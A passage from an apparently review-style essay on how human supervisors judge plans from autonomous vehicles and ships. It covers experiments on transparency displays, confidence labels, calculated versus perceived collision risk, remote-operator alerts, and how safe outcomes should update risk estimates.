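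The same paper combines six experiments that used versions of this task. On average, the fuller display helped participants tell good plans from bad, shortened their decisions, reduced their perceived workload and raised their trust. Participants judged plans better because they accepted more of the good ones, with no reliable change in how often they rejected bad ones. A supervisor with such a display would recall fewer vehicles unnecessarily but would still approve about as many bad plans.

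Not every experiment shows this pattern. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) describes one in which transparency increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections. The Australian results still deserve considerable weight because the researchers tested a single task repeatedly and reported their null results.

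Tatasciore and colleagues also let people choose when to see the fuller display, reasoning that someone who asks for an explanation will read it properly. Participants asked for it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, which had 88 students. They asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but about a fifth of all participants never asked. Having the choice did not improve their decisions compared with either fixed display.

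A recommendation may discourage people from studying the rest of the screen. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) varied the extra information and the recommendation separately. Participants seemed to study the information more closely when the system recommended nothing. However, the information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it, and recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. Hiding the planner's choice to make supervisors think harder would therefore risk making their decisions slower and less accurate.

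### When more is at stake

A supervisor should check a plan more carefully when a mistake would be expensive. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people do this by varying how much money participants could lose if they chose the wrong vehicle. Participants could use a calculator to check an automated aid's advice, but each check also cost them money.

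When more money was at stake, people checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, though they also reported a higher workload. Greater transparency reduced checking and removed the extra time people otherwise spent on high-stakes decisions, but it did not make decisions more accurate.

Loft and colleagues consider this a benefit, and it was one in their experiment, because people saved effort without losing accuracy. It would be less beneficial if the explanation and the plan shared an error. For example, if a planner uses an old chart that omits a reef, its explanation will correctly describe the route as avoiding every obstacle on that chart, and a supervisor who reads the explanation instead of checking a newer chart will approve the plan.

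Tatasciore and colleagues used the same kind of payment in their first experiment, with "Low" in blue or "High" in red beside each mission. These labels did not reliably affect how accurate people's decisions were or how often they asked for the fuller display. The participants had no calculator, so they may have had fewer ways to act on the warning. In both experiments, "risk" meant the money that a mistake would cost, and a mission labelled "High" was no more likely to go wrong.

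### Confidence in each recommendation

A system can state how likely its advice is to be right instead of explaining its reasoning. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a test of this with the Recommender and 131 students. About half of them saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers explained that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the system's accuracy matched them. Overall, its advice was right 75% of the time.

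The students clearly used the labels. When the system was only somewhat confident, they took longer, reported a heavier workload and rejected more advice, both right and wrong. When it was highly confident, they accepted more of both. Their ability to tell right from wrong advice did not reliably differ between the two labels, and they were no more accurate overall than students who saw no labels.

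A simple calculation suggests that participants had little to gain from the labels, so this result may not show a failure to use good information. Suppose a participant checks every plan and, like supervisor C, finds an apparent fault in 60% of the wrong plans and 10% of the right ones. Without the labels, the participant does best by rejecting every plan that seems faulty, and 82.5% of their decisions will be correct.

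With the labels, the participant should still reject a plan that seems faulty when the system is somewhat confident, because the plan has only a 20% chance of being right. But they should accept it when the system is highly confident, because it then has a 60% chance of being right. Using the labels perfectly raises the share of correct decisions to 84%, a gain of only 1.5 percentage points, which an experiment could easily miss.

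Confidence is worth more when one mistake is much worse than the other. If accepting a wrong plan does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, a supervisor should accept a plan only when:

chance that the plan is wrong < 1/(1 + k)

When k is 9, the supervisor should approve a plan only if its chance of being wrong is below 10%. Without confidence labels, even a plan with no apparent fault has a 13% chance of being wrong, so the supervisor should refuse every plan. With the labels, that chance is 5% for plans marked highly confident and 23% for plans marked somewhat confident, so the supervisor can approve the first group and refuse the second. In many vehicle decisions, approving a bad plan is similarly much worse than refusing a good one, so the null result with students may understate how useful the labels are to a supervisor.

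How much accuracy differs between confidence labels also matters. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which confidence displays made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice about ice on an aircraft. Low-confidence advice was right 25% of the time, compared with 89% for high-confidence advice, so pilots could do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice. Some did, which meant they also rejected the quarter of it that was right.

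### A confidence figure for collision avoidance

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) hoped that showing a confidence figure would correct how people complied with a ship's collision-avoidance aid, but it did not. Using their own computers, 56 psychology students steered a simulated ship past one other vessel. The aid told them to turn left, turn right or stay on course, and 24 of its 32 recommendations to turn were right. Half of the students also saw how confident the aid was.

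Students who saw the confidence figure followed 76.2% of the correct advice to turn, while students who didn't see it followed 74.5%. Those who saw it also followed more of the wrong advice (60.6% versus 51.3%). Neither difference is statistically significant, and the figure had no significant effect on trust or on how far apart the ships passed.

The figures themselves may be part of the reason, because they covered a much narrower range than the aid's actual accuracy:

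| Difficulty of the encounter | Confidence shown | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% |

The displayed figures ranked the encounters correctly but made the easy ones look riskier than they were and the hard ones safer. A student who took the figures literally would have seen little difference between an easy encounter and a hard one, although the advice was never wrong in easy encounters and was wrong about two times in five in hard ones. A display with accurate figures could have had a larger effect.

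The students also seem to have learned something about the aid's reliability without help. Across both groups, they followed an average of 81% of its advice in easy encounters, 73% in moderate ones and 64% in hard ones. Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to rely on the aid more when the problem was hard. They think feedback after each encounter taught the students where the aid made mistakes. Supervisors at sea rarely get such quick feedback, so a confidence figure might be more useful to them.

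In their other experiment, Pharmer and colleagues explained the aid's rules to 72 students beforehand. Collision regulations generally favour turning right to pass behind the other ship, and students in an earlier study had followed only 48% of the aid's correct advice to turn left. The 72 students, who knew that the aid had already taken the regulations into account, followed 61%. They also followed less of its wrong advice (68%, down from 85%).

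Both results improved, but they come from separate experiments, and the researchers had changed the aid's calculations as well as the instructions. The students were still poor at spotting errors, since they followed 72% of the correct advice to turn and 68% of the wrong advice. Their overall compliance had moved closer to the aid's reliability of 87.5%, so here again overall compliance was a poor measure of how well they judged the advice.

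### What professional navigators understood

The strongest evidence from professionals concerns their understanding of a system rather than their decisions. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

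More transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. In complex traffic, it also offset the difficulty they otherwise had in understanding the system's reasoning. But when the display included that reasoning, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions, and the researchers warn against using this design where time is short.

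These navigators resemble the supervisors of autonomous ships much more closely than psychology students do. The displays were also developed from a long study of real navigation. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, describes how 11 navigators were observed and interviewed about how they avoid collisions. In the Australian experiments, people could see the system's mistakes and still did not reject more of them. Understanding a manoeuvre should help a navigator reject a bad one, but those results are a reason not to assume that it will.

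Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, had nautical students and licensed navigators use a simulator that added several layers of information, including labels, diagrams and simulations of what would happen next. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict the situation. However, the layers did not improve every aspect of their situation awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency toward passive decision-making.

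A preview of the ship's future track could make the manoeuvre look settled and so encourage navigators to be passive. Passivity does no harm when the manoeuvre is good, so how much harm it does depends on what the same navigators do when the system is wrong. Their preference for a display layer doesn't show what they would do in that case.

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) studies contrastive explanations for the supervision of autonomous ships, which explain why the system chose one manoeuvre over another. For example, a screen might show that turning right leaves 900 m between the ships while slowing down leaves 400 m. A navigator could check these distances against the radar, which is much harder to do with a statement that the system is "72% confident". Pharmer and colleagues also suggest comparing the distances that different manoeuvres would leave.

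### Ambiguous information in a convoy

Extra information can also make people less careful. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a simulated military convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and a ground robot while also watching for targets. Icons on a map marked potential events along the route, messages from a commander confirmed whether there was activity ahead, and a software agent sometimes recommended a detour. The researchers treated accepting a wrong recommendation as a sign of complacency.

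In the first experiment, participants had information about the current route but not about the detour. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. When the researchers added ambiguous information, complacency rose again, performance fell, and trust matched the agent's reliability less well.

Showing uncertainty may not help a supervisor who has no way to resolve it. In a hypothetical case, a supervisor who reads "detour recommended because of fog" can ask whether fog matters for this convoy. If the message adds that the fog report is several hours old, the supervisor has to decide whether the fog has cleared, and may have no way to find out. The added detail is accurate and relevant, but without a way to check, the supervisor cannot use it, and the easiest response is to accept the agent's recommendation.

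In the second experiment, participants also had information about potential events on the detour. The agent's reasoning now had little effect on complacency, probably because people could compare the routes themselves. Ambiguous information still appeared to encourage complacency, since people decided faster and performed worse with it. Differences between participants also mattered more than in the first experiment. Wright and colleagues conclude that giving people more information about their surroundings may offset some of the harm from a confusing explanation.

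Seeing two sources disagree seems to make supervisors more likely to intervene. For their master's thesis, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) showed 33 participants videos of a ground vehicle carrying supplies while a drone flew ahead of it. Half the time, the drone's view conflicted with the ground vehicle's sensors. Participants were more likely to take manual control when the two conflicted, but they didn't take significantly longer to decide.

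The conflict gave them something concrete to look at, whereas Wright's participants had a single recommendation with an unclear qualification. But a supervisor who takes control may be rejecting a safe plan. The drone is ahead of the ground vehicle, so its view may be out of date by the time the vehicle arrives, and a supervisor who intervenes whenever the drone and vehicle disagree will stop many safe journeys.

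### Why the results differ

The system's reliability explains some of the disagreement. Mercado and colleagues' agent was wrong in three of eight missions, so participants had good reason to examine every plan. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of reliability directly. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, they varied both the Recommender's transparency and how often it was right. According to the summary in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, more transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable system but not from the more reliable one.

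This is a problem for applying the favourable results to a working planner. Organisations normally deploy a planner only if it is rarely wrong, and people stop using the explanation to look for errors when the planner is rarely wrong. Training could include deliberately bad plans to keep supervisors in practice, much as these experiments do, but none of them tested whether the habit lasts.

People also need a way to check the information on the screen. With the Recommender's graphs, they could compare the symbols with the map, but participants in Wright's first experiment had nothing to compare the detour with. A confidence label gives people a reason to check without showing them where to look. Being able to check isn't enough by itself, since correct rejections did not reliably increase even with the graphs.

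Workload could make a confidence label more or less useful. The students in the Australian confidence experiment had only one task and up to 25 seconds for each decision. The researchers suggest that confidence might help more when people have other work to do and must choose which advice to check. That would apply to a person who watches many vehicles. But Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which transparency did not offset the harm that a second task or severe time pressure did to people's decisions.

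Practice also affects whether the fuller display helps. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, it improved discrimination compared with the basic display among students who used it in the last of three blocks, but made no difference to those who used it in the first. Two and a half hours in a laboratory may therefore be too little to show what an experienced supervisor could do with it. Experts could also have learned shortcuts that make them ignore it. No experiment described here has counted correct rejections by professional supervisors over months of work.

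### Risk is a different kind of information

These experiments are often grouped together as studies of transparency or uncertainty, although they put quite different things on the screen:

| Information on the screen | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Reasons for a plan, or its expected outcome | Tatasciore and colleagues; van de Merwe and colleagues; Madsen and colleagues |
| Reasons together with uncertainty about the plan or environment | Mercado and colleagues; Stowers and colleagues |
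| Chance that the advice is right | *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*; Pharmer and colleagues |
| Money lost through a wrong decision | Loft and colleagues; Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment |
| Places where something might happen on a route | Wright and colleagues |

None of these studies appears to have shown the probability that a plan would end in a collision or the loss of a vehicle. The convoy experiments came closest by marking potential events on the route with icons, but the icons didn't show how likely an event was or how much harm it would do.

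Results about confidence cannot replace results about risk, because a planner can be confident in a recommendation that is too risky to accept. Suppose an organisation accepts at most a 2% chance of losing the vehicle, and the planner recommends a route with a 3% chance over one with a 5% chance. The recommendation is correct, and the planner may justifiably be 95% confident in it, but the supervisor should refuse both routes. The supervisor could see this from the two risk figures but not from the confidence figure. Participants in the Recommender task could not refuse both options, because they had to choose one of two vehicles.

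A risk figure would also make some apparent mistakes easier to interpret. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, the aid sometimes advised students to stay on course, and this advice was always correct by the researchers' scoring, which balanced safety against efficiency. Students ignored it about a quarter of the time. Among students who followed it only some of the time, the ships passed about twice as far apart when they ignored it. The researchers scored these turns as wrong rejections, but some of the students may have understood the situation and wanted a wider margin.

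## Does calculated risk on the road match the risk people feel?

People may want a wider margin than a planner recommends because the situation feels dangerous, regardless of the calculated risk. Perceived risk is easiest to study on the road, where researchers have asked many people how dangerous particular moments seem. Most participants took the role of passengers, who cannot control the vehicle, so the results may not hold for drivers or remote supervisors.

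### How a driving system calculates collision risk

A driving system plans its own path but has to predict where everyone else will go. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025), a paper on overtaking in autonomous racing, treats the other car's future as a distribution of possible trajectories. The probability of a collision is the share of that distribution in which the outlines of the two cars overlap at some point. If a planner drew 1,000 trajectories for the other car and 15 led to an overlap, the estimate would be 1.5%.

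The calculated risk covers only the period the planner predicts. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also estimates the chance of a collision at any time within the planning horizon, which it notes is typically short.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, include severity as well. They define risk as the expected severity of a collision:

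R = ∫ s(z) p(z) dz

Here z is a possible situation, described by the other vehicle's position, heading and speed, p(z) is how likely that situation is, and s(z) is how severe the collision would be. The integral covers only situations in which the vehicles overlap. Severity can depend on which parts of the vehicles meet, such as front to side or front to rear. In the example that Tolksdorf and colleagues programmed, it also depends on kinetic energy, which rises with the square of speed. A 0.5% chance of a collision at 15 m/s is then riskier than a 2% chance of one at 5 m/s, because the faster collision is a quarter as likely but has nine times the energy.

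To make the calculation fast enough for use while driving, the method covers each vehicle with overlapping circles that extend slightly beyond its real outline. If the predictions are right, this can make the collision probability too high but never too low. The method also assumes that the car's own motion is known exactly and that errors in the other vehicle's position, heading and speed are independent.

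Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that passengers may feel unsafe even when a plan involves no collision. They also cite research in which risk measures of this kind correlated with perceived risk. For a display's designer, the useful cases are those where calculated and perceived risk diverge.

### Measuring perceived risk over time

A single rating at the end of a drive doesn't show when the person felt afraid, so some researchers record the feeling as it changes. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) reports how safe human drivers felt throughout a merging manoeuvre while sharing the road with an automated vehicle. One driver complained that the other car "didn't know what he wanted to do—accelerate or stop".

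He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reading minds on the road*, collected far more data by using short videos. They recruited 2,164 people online, mainly in Europe, and showed them simulated motorway driving as seen from an automated car. The 105 events included a car ahead braking hard, a car merging and then braking, a neighbouring car changing lanes, and the automated car joining dense traffic. They varied factors such as speed and the gap between vehicles.

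The researchers cut each 30- or 36-second event into six-second clips. After each clip, participants used a slider from 0 to 10 to rate how risky its most dangerous moment had seemed. Each participant was due to see 16 events, or 84 clips. The final dataset has 141,628 ratings, which the researchers describe as 236 hours of continuous perceived risk. That figure is the number of ratings multiplied by six seconds. Participants gave only one number per clip, and the researchers inferred the rest.

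In the current version of the study, they infer the curve with this model:

r(t) = b(t) + F[w₁k₁(t − τ₁), w₂k₂(t − τ₂), …]

r(t) is the perceived risk at time t, and b(t) is a baseline to which it returns. Each k is a typical rise and fall in fear after something happens, such as a car starting to brake, and τ is the time at which it happens in the script. The weight w is how strongly that person reacted, and F is a rule for combining reactions that overlap. The model chooses the weights and the baseline so that the highest point of the curve in each clip comes close to the person's rating.

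Suppose someone rates three clips as 3, 8 and 4. The ratings show that the second clip contained the worst moment. The timing within that clip, with fear peaking just after the other car braked and fading over a few seconds, comes from the script and the shape of k. The researchers took that shape from a separate simulator study in which people reported risk continuously with a handset. That study is a reasonable source, but the details within each clip are weaker evidence than the differences between clips.

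The researchers also dropped a person's ratings for an event if they correlated below 0.3 with the group's average pattern. If all 2,164 people had rated 84 clips, there would have been about 182,000 ratings, so this step may have removed about a fifth of them. It would have excluded ratings from people who moved the slider at random, but also from people who found different moments frightening than the group did. The dataset therefore probably makes people look more alike than they are.

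A curve of perceived risk over time can show whether fear was brief or prolonged. The index used by He and colleagues measures this by subtracting the lowest value in a clip from every value, then dividing the square of the average by the average of the squares. If perceived risk is 6 for one second and 0 for the other five, the average is 1 and the index is 0.17. If it is 2 for three seconds and 0 for the other three, the average is still 1 but the index is 0.5. A car programmed only to avoid peaks would strongly favor the second clip, although the passenger's average perceived risk is the same in both.

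They also add up perceived risk over time, which gives 6 rating-seconds for each of these clips. This total measures how much unease a person went through and is unrelated to a planner's used risk. A passenger could build up a large total on a drive with almost no chance of a crash.

### Where the two part

Short gaps and high speeds raised perceived risk in most of the events, as any collision model would predict. Uncertainty about what another vehicle would do next also strongly affected it. When a car merged and then braked, the best predictor of perceived risk was how hard the automated car would have to brake if the merging car did something unexpected. A car driving steadily alongside caused little alarm unless it moved sideways unpredictably.

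For that steady neighbour, the calculated risk could be higher than the perceived risk. Suppose the sensor measures a 1 m gap between the two cars, and its sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.4 m. If the error follows a bell curve, the calculated chance that the cars already overlap is 0.6%. A passenger who can see the gap would reasonably dismiss this figure, because it reflects the sensor's error more than the neighbour's behaviour.

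The opposite happens when one car follows another too closely at a constant speed. One measure of danger is the deceleration needed to avoid a crash:

deceleration = (difference in speed)² / (2 × gap)

A car following 5 m behind another at 120 km/h is only 0.15 seconds behind it. If both cars travel at the same speed, the formula gives zero, but people already feel the danger of the short gap. If the car in front were suddenly 30 km/h slower, the follower would need to brake at about 7 m/s², close to the limit for an emergency stop.

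He and colleagues found this difference when testing two models built on the physics of driving. Both models matched the peaks in perceived risk well but were less accurate when vehicles stayed close together at a steady distance. Neural networks trained on the ratings predicted perceived risk with an average error below 3%. When the gap was short and steady, people's fear was more sensible than a formula that considers only current motion. A planner that included the chance of sudden braking would also calculate a high risk for that gap, so part of the mismatch comes from the choice of calculation rather than from human error.

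The two physics models are designed to predict perceived risk, and He and colleagues did not compare the ratings with real chances of a collision. Their results can therefore show which situations feel riskier than others, but not how much people overestimate or underestimate the danger. The participants also felt no braking and had no control over the car. They watched a screen, much as a remote supervisor does, but nobody was relying on them to act.

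### When a driver has not noticed another car

People can also feel safe because they have missed something. Puphal, Hirano and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Human Factors in Risk Maps for Robust and Foresighted Driver Warning*, accounted for this in a planner called Risk Maps. The original planner calculates the risk of driving at different speeds over the next few seconds, then picks the speed with the best balance of risk, progress and comfort. Puphal and colleagues run it twice, once with the real traffic and once with the traffic as the driver seems to understand it.

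The driver's version can contain three kinds of error. A notice error removes a vehicle that the driver hasn't seen. A forecast error gives a vehicle the wrong speed, and an inference error gives it the wrong future path. The system predicts what a driver with these beliefs would do, then calculates the risk of that action in the real traffic. If that risk is high, it warns the driver.

In one simulation, a motorcyclist wants to change lanes to pass a slow car and has not noticed another car coming up behind in the next lane. The rider's map therefore shows no danger in keeping a constant speed, but the real map shows that doing so leads to a collision. The system warned at 3.3 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for a simpler system that assumed everyone would keep the same speed.

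Some errors make people overestimate risk. When the simulated rider overestimated the other car's speed, the lane change looked more dangerous than it was, so the rider waited and then changed lanes abruptly once the car had passed. The new system gave no earlier warning in that case, but it warned about three seconds earlier when the rider wrongly expected the other car to change lanes too. In two simulated junctions, it warned 2.9 and 3.6 seconds earlier.

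No people took part in these simulations, and the researchers gave the system the error the rider was making. A real system would have to infer the error from signs such as where the rider looked. If it wrongly inferred that a rider had missed a car, it could give a needless warning. The comparison also favoured the new system because its warning threshold was ten times lower. Puphal and colleagues justify the lower threshold on the grounds that the new system gives lower readings when the rider makes no error, but they set both thresholds using only four scenarios.

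A lack of warnings from the vehicle can have a similar effect on real drivers. *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), a study of real-world videos, found that drivers perceived less risk when a car had trouble planning its route at a fork but gave no reminder. Drivers also tended to judge risk by how bad an accident would be rather than how likely it was, and might not intervene if the result seemed minor. Such a driver could ignore a 20% chance of scraping a kerb, while a planner that limits the probability of any collision would treat it as a serious problem.

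### Telling drivers that the car is unsure

In 2013, two experiments tested ways to warn drivers about an automated car's limits. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath displayed a schematic face with an uncertain expression in the instrument panel when the situation was unclear. Drivers who saw it had more time before a possible collision when they took over. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues showed the car's certainty as seven bars. Participants who saw the bars could look away from the road for longer than those who didn't, yet took control faster when necessary.

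Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) note in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* that the face raised trust while the bars lowered it. Takeovers were better after both displays, so a higher trust score does not reliably indicate a better display.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested a heartbeat display in *Automation Transparency* (2019). Thirty-four licensed drivers searched for targets on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes. For half of them, the instrument panel showed an animated heart and a heart rate that rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog, which can interfere with a car's sensors. Near the end, the car alerted the driver to take over, seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

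| Measure | With heartbeat | Without heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Time from request to first response | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Shortest time to collision during takeover | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

The display made no statistically significant difference to response time, but drivers who had it took over significantly more safely and smoothly, probably because they already knew what was around them. They looked at the road more as the fog thickened and answered more questions about the traffic correctly. Their trust in the car also fell as visibility did, while the trust of drivers without the display did not change, even though they could see the same fog.

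Even in clear weather, drivers who had the display completed fewer searches, reported more effort and disliked having to check it constantly. Before the takeover, they spent about 12% of the time looking at it. Helldin and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, since the bars let people spend longer on other tasks. Kunze and colleagues later moved the information to a light strip and a vibrating seat, which let drivers keep their eyes on the road.

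The heartbeat display also correctly indicated high risk at the only failure, which happened in thick fog. A real car can fail in clear weather or drive through fog without trouble. If it failed in clear weather, drivers who had learned to relax at 50 beats a minute might be less prepared than drivers with no display.

Colley and colleagues later tried to show what the car is unsure about by drawing other vehicles' predicted paths, and the car's own planned path, over videos of automated driving. In two online studies, with 280 and 238 people, colour conveyed the uncertainty of a prediction best. People felt safer when they saw the other vehicles' paths, and trusted the car more when they saw its own. Participants watched as passengers and never had to take over. The car was not actually safer, because the drawings did not change how it drove.

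### Showing a safety driver the planner's concepts

A safety driver can feel confident about a car for the wrong reason. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tried to correct this with a system called CW-Net. They started with a planner that had learned from 80 hours of expert driving and chose paths by scoring them. CW-Net replaces the last scoring step. It estimates how well the situation matches concepts such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist", then calculates the score from those estimates alone. The percentages on the dashboard therefore show what the planner used to choose a path, rather than an explanation made up afterwards.

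One experienced safety driver tested the system in a real car on a closed course and a private lot. The car kept stopping just before a pick-up area. The driver assumed the area was the cause, but the display showed a high figure for "Close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the figure fell and the car set off again.

At another spot, the car stopped beside a traffic cone. The display suggested that the planner had wrongly detected a stopped vehicle, so the team removed the cone. The car still stopped in the same place, which ruled out the cone as the cause.

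In the third case, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the figure for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on the automation at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that this caution was correct, because the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist and a separate set of safety rules had stopped the car.

A supervisor could easily misread "cyclist: less than 1%" on this display as the chance of hitting the cyclist and relax, when the low figure was actually the reason to worry. In tests on recorded driving, CW-Net found 77% of the cases where a concept applied, but only 23% of its detections were correct. A false detection can still explain what the car is doing, as the imaginary stopped vehicle did, but it is poor evidence about the road.

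Kenny and colleagues then showed reconstructions of the three events to 120 people online. Those who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed less with the driver's original mistaken belief (an average rating of 3.4) than those who saw a generic explanation (5.5). This supports the idea that the explanations weaken a wrong belief, but it doesn't show that people could predict the car's next mistake. The evidence from real driving is limited to a set of useful cases, because there was only one safety driver on the course.

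### Letting a person correct the system's estimate

Sometimes the person understands the danger better than the system does. In *Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction* (Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2023), 18 licensed drivers in a simulator judged whether pedestrians were about to cross. People are often good at this because they notice when someone is looking at a phone or facing away from the road.

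The car travelled at up to 50 km/h while the participants played Tetris. When the system was unsure about a pedestrian, it assumed that the person would cross and sounded an alarm six seconds before it would begin to brake. At 50 km/h, the alarm came about 130 m before the pedestrian. If the participant did nothing, the car slowed down and stopped. If the pedestrian was only standing there, the participant could prevent the stop in one of these ways:

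- Press the accelerator, with or without a screen showing what the system had detected.
- Look at the screen and press a button on the steering wheel.
- Touch the pedestrian on the screen.

Touching the pedestrian on the touchscreen was the most accurate method, and the button was the least accurate. When a pedestrian was about to cross, participants made the wrong choice twice as often with the button as with the touchscreen. Participants using the accelerator were less accurate with the extra screen than without it. Kuribayashi and colleagues think the screen divided their attention, and that touching the pedestrian avoided this by putting the information and the control in the same place. The ranking is tentative because there were so few participants. Of the measures of speed and distance from a collision, only the variation in speed differed significantly between methods.

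Under this design, people only need to cancel false alarms and never have to find a danger that the system missed. But cancelling a correct alarm removes a protection. Kuribayashi and colleagues intended emergency braking to catch that mistake at close range, but left it out of the experiment. They also tested people in the driver's seat, and a remote supervisor with a delayed or narrow video image might be worse at judging what a pedestrian intends.

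### A reassuring alert for remote operators

Bogg and Birrell's test of an amber alert is the road experiment closest to remote supervision. Twenty-four people acted as operators and watched three, five, seven or nine automated cars on a large screen. They had to notice any car that was stuck and pass it to a colleague. Each video had a coloured border, a timer showing how long the car had been stopped, and a short message such as "Stopped In Congestion".

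A green border meant the car was moving, amber meant it had stopped but probably only for a while, and red meant it might be unable to continue. The interface labelled these low, medium and high risk, although they described the chance of being stuck, not the chance of harm. The border normally turned amber after ten seconds at a standstill. In the last event for one car in each trial, the researchers left out the amber border.

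Without the amber border alert, people intervened more often, both when the stopped car needed help and when it didn't. The researchers had expected them to miss more problems. The alert had therefore prevented some necessary interventions as well as some unnecessary ones. It made people more willing to wait, but there was no sign that it helped them tell whether a stopped car needed help.

Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a bias towards action. An unexplained stop is uncomfortable to watch, and doing something feels more responsible than waiting. The amber border suggested that the car had detected the problem. Another, simpler explanation is that participants had learned that a stopped car turns amber, so a car that stopped without changing colour may have looked faulty. Calling for help would then have been sensible.

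The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, with a correlation of 0.83. They had a reason beyond impatience, because the stops designed to prompt intervention lasted 51 seconds on average, while most harmless stops were much shorter. The main exceptions were stops for passengers getting in or out. These accounted for 54% of all unnecessary interventions, and the ones where people intervened unnecessarily averaged 45 seconds. Several participants said they could not tell how far along the passengers were in getting in or out, and some suggested a camera inside the car or more messages.

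Messages had the strongest influence on whether participants intervened. Participants helped 92% of the time when a car requested help, and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. Bogg and Birrell recommend that a car send a message to confirm that all is well and send nothing when it is uncertain. A failed connection would then also alert the operator, but an operator watching nine cars would have to notice the missing message.

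### Should a display follow perceived risk or correct it?

The best case for following perceived risk concerns passengers. He et al. suggest that a car that can predict its passengers' fear could leave a larger gap, brake more gently or signal what it is about to do. A frightened passenger gains little from reading that the chance of a crash is 0.01%, and a longer gap may also make the drive safer. This supports changing how the car drives, which doesn't require changing the risk figure on the screen.

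Drivers and supervisors can also be right when they feel more risk than the planner calculates. If a display stays green while the car follows 5 m behind another at 120 km/h, people will stop believing the display, and they will be right to. Fear that the calculation cannot explain may mean the model is missing something, so designers should investigate it before they try to talk people out of it.

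But a display that always followed perceived risk would show people only what they already felt. It would not warn the motorcyclist who had not seen the car behind, which is when a warning is most useful. It would also make a risk bound meaningless. Suppose a supervisor may approve plans with a risk of up to 2%. If the planner calculated 1% for a plan that felt like 4%, the display would show 4% and the supervisor would have to refuse a permitted plan. If it calculated 4% for a plan that felt like 1%, the supervisor would unknowingly approve a plan that exceeded the bound.

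The risk figure should therefore come from the calculation, and the display should be designed to correct a supervisor who has missed something. A number alone does this poorly because the supervisor cannot tell whether they or the planner made the mistake. A message such as "Car approaching from behind on the left" gives a driver something to check, and "Waiting for a passenger to board" does the same for a remote operator who is about to intervene.

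People also need to be able to correct the system. Kuribayashi's drivers could tell it that a pedestrian was not going to cross, and Kenny's safety driver was right to be more cautious than the car's safe stops seemed to require. No experiment appears to have compared a display that follows perceived risk with one that corrects it, for drivers or for remote supervisors. Until one does, a cautious design would let supervisors make the car more cautious immediately but ask them for a reason before they override a warning.

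## Do supervisors accept more risk after safe outcomes?

A supervisor's sense of danger can also change between missions, even if the display shows the same risk. After an underwater vehicle returns from 20 missions that each had a 5% risk of loss, the 21st may feel safer than the first. Whether the supervisor should think it safer depends on how well anyone knew the risk beforehand.

### How much a safe return should change the estimate

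Suppose the supervisor knows that the risk of losing the vehicle is exactly 5%. For example, before every launch an engineer could draw a ball from a bag of 100, sink the vehicle if the ball is one of the five red ones, and then put the ball back. The supervisor would learn nothing about the risk from safe returns, however many there were, because the bag is the same every time. Even 20 safe returns in a row wouldn't be surprising, since that happens 36% of the time at a 5% risk.

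Real risks are seldom known like this. Suppose instead that the 5% is an average of two possibilities that the supervisor considers equally likely, a risk of 1% per mission and a risk of 9%. As with the legs of a single mission, each safe return makes the lower risk more likely. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the risk is really 9% after n safe missions:

P(9% | n safe missions) = 0.91ⁿ / (0.91ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ)

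| Safe missions so far | Chance that the true risk is 9% | Estimated risk of the next mission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 48% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 1.1% |

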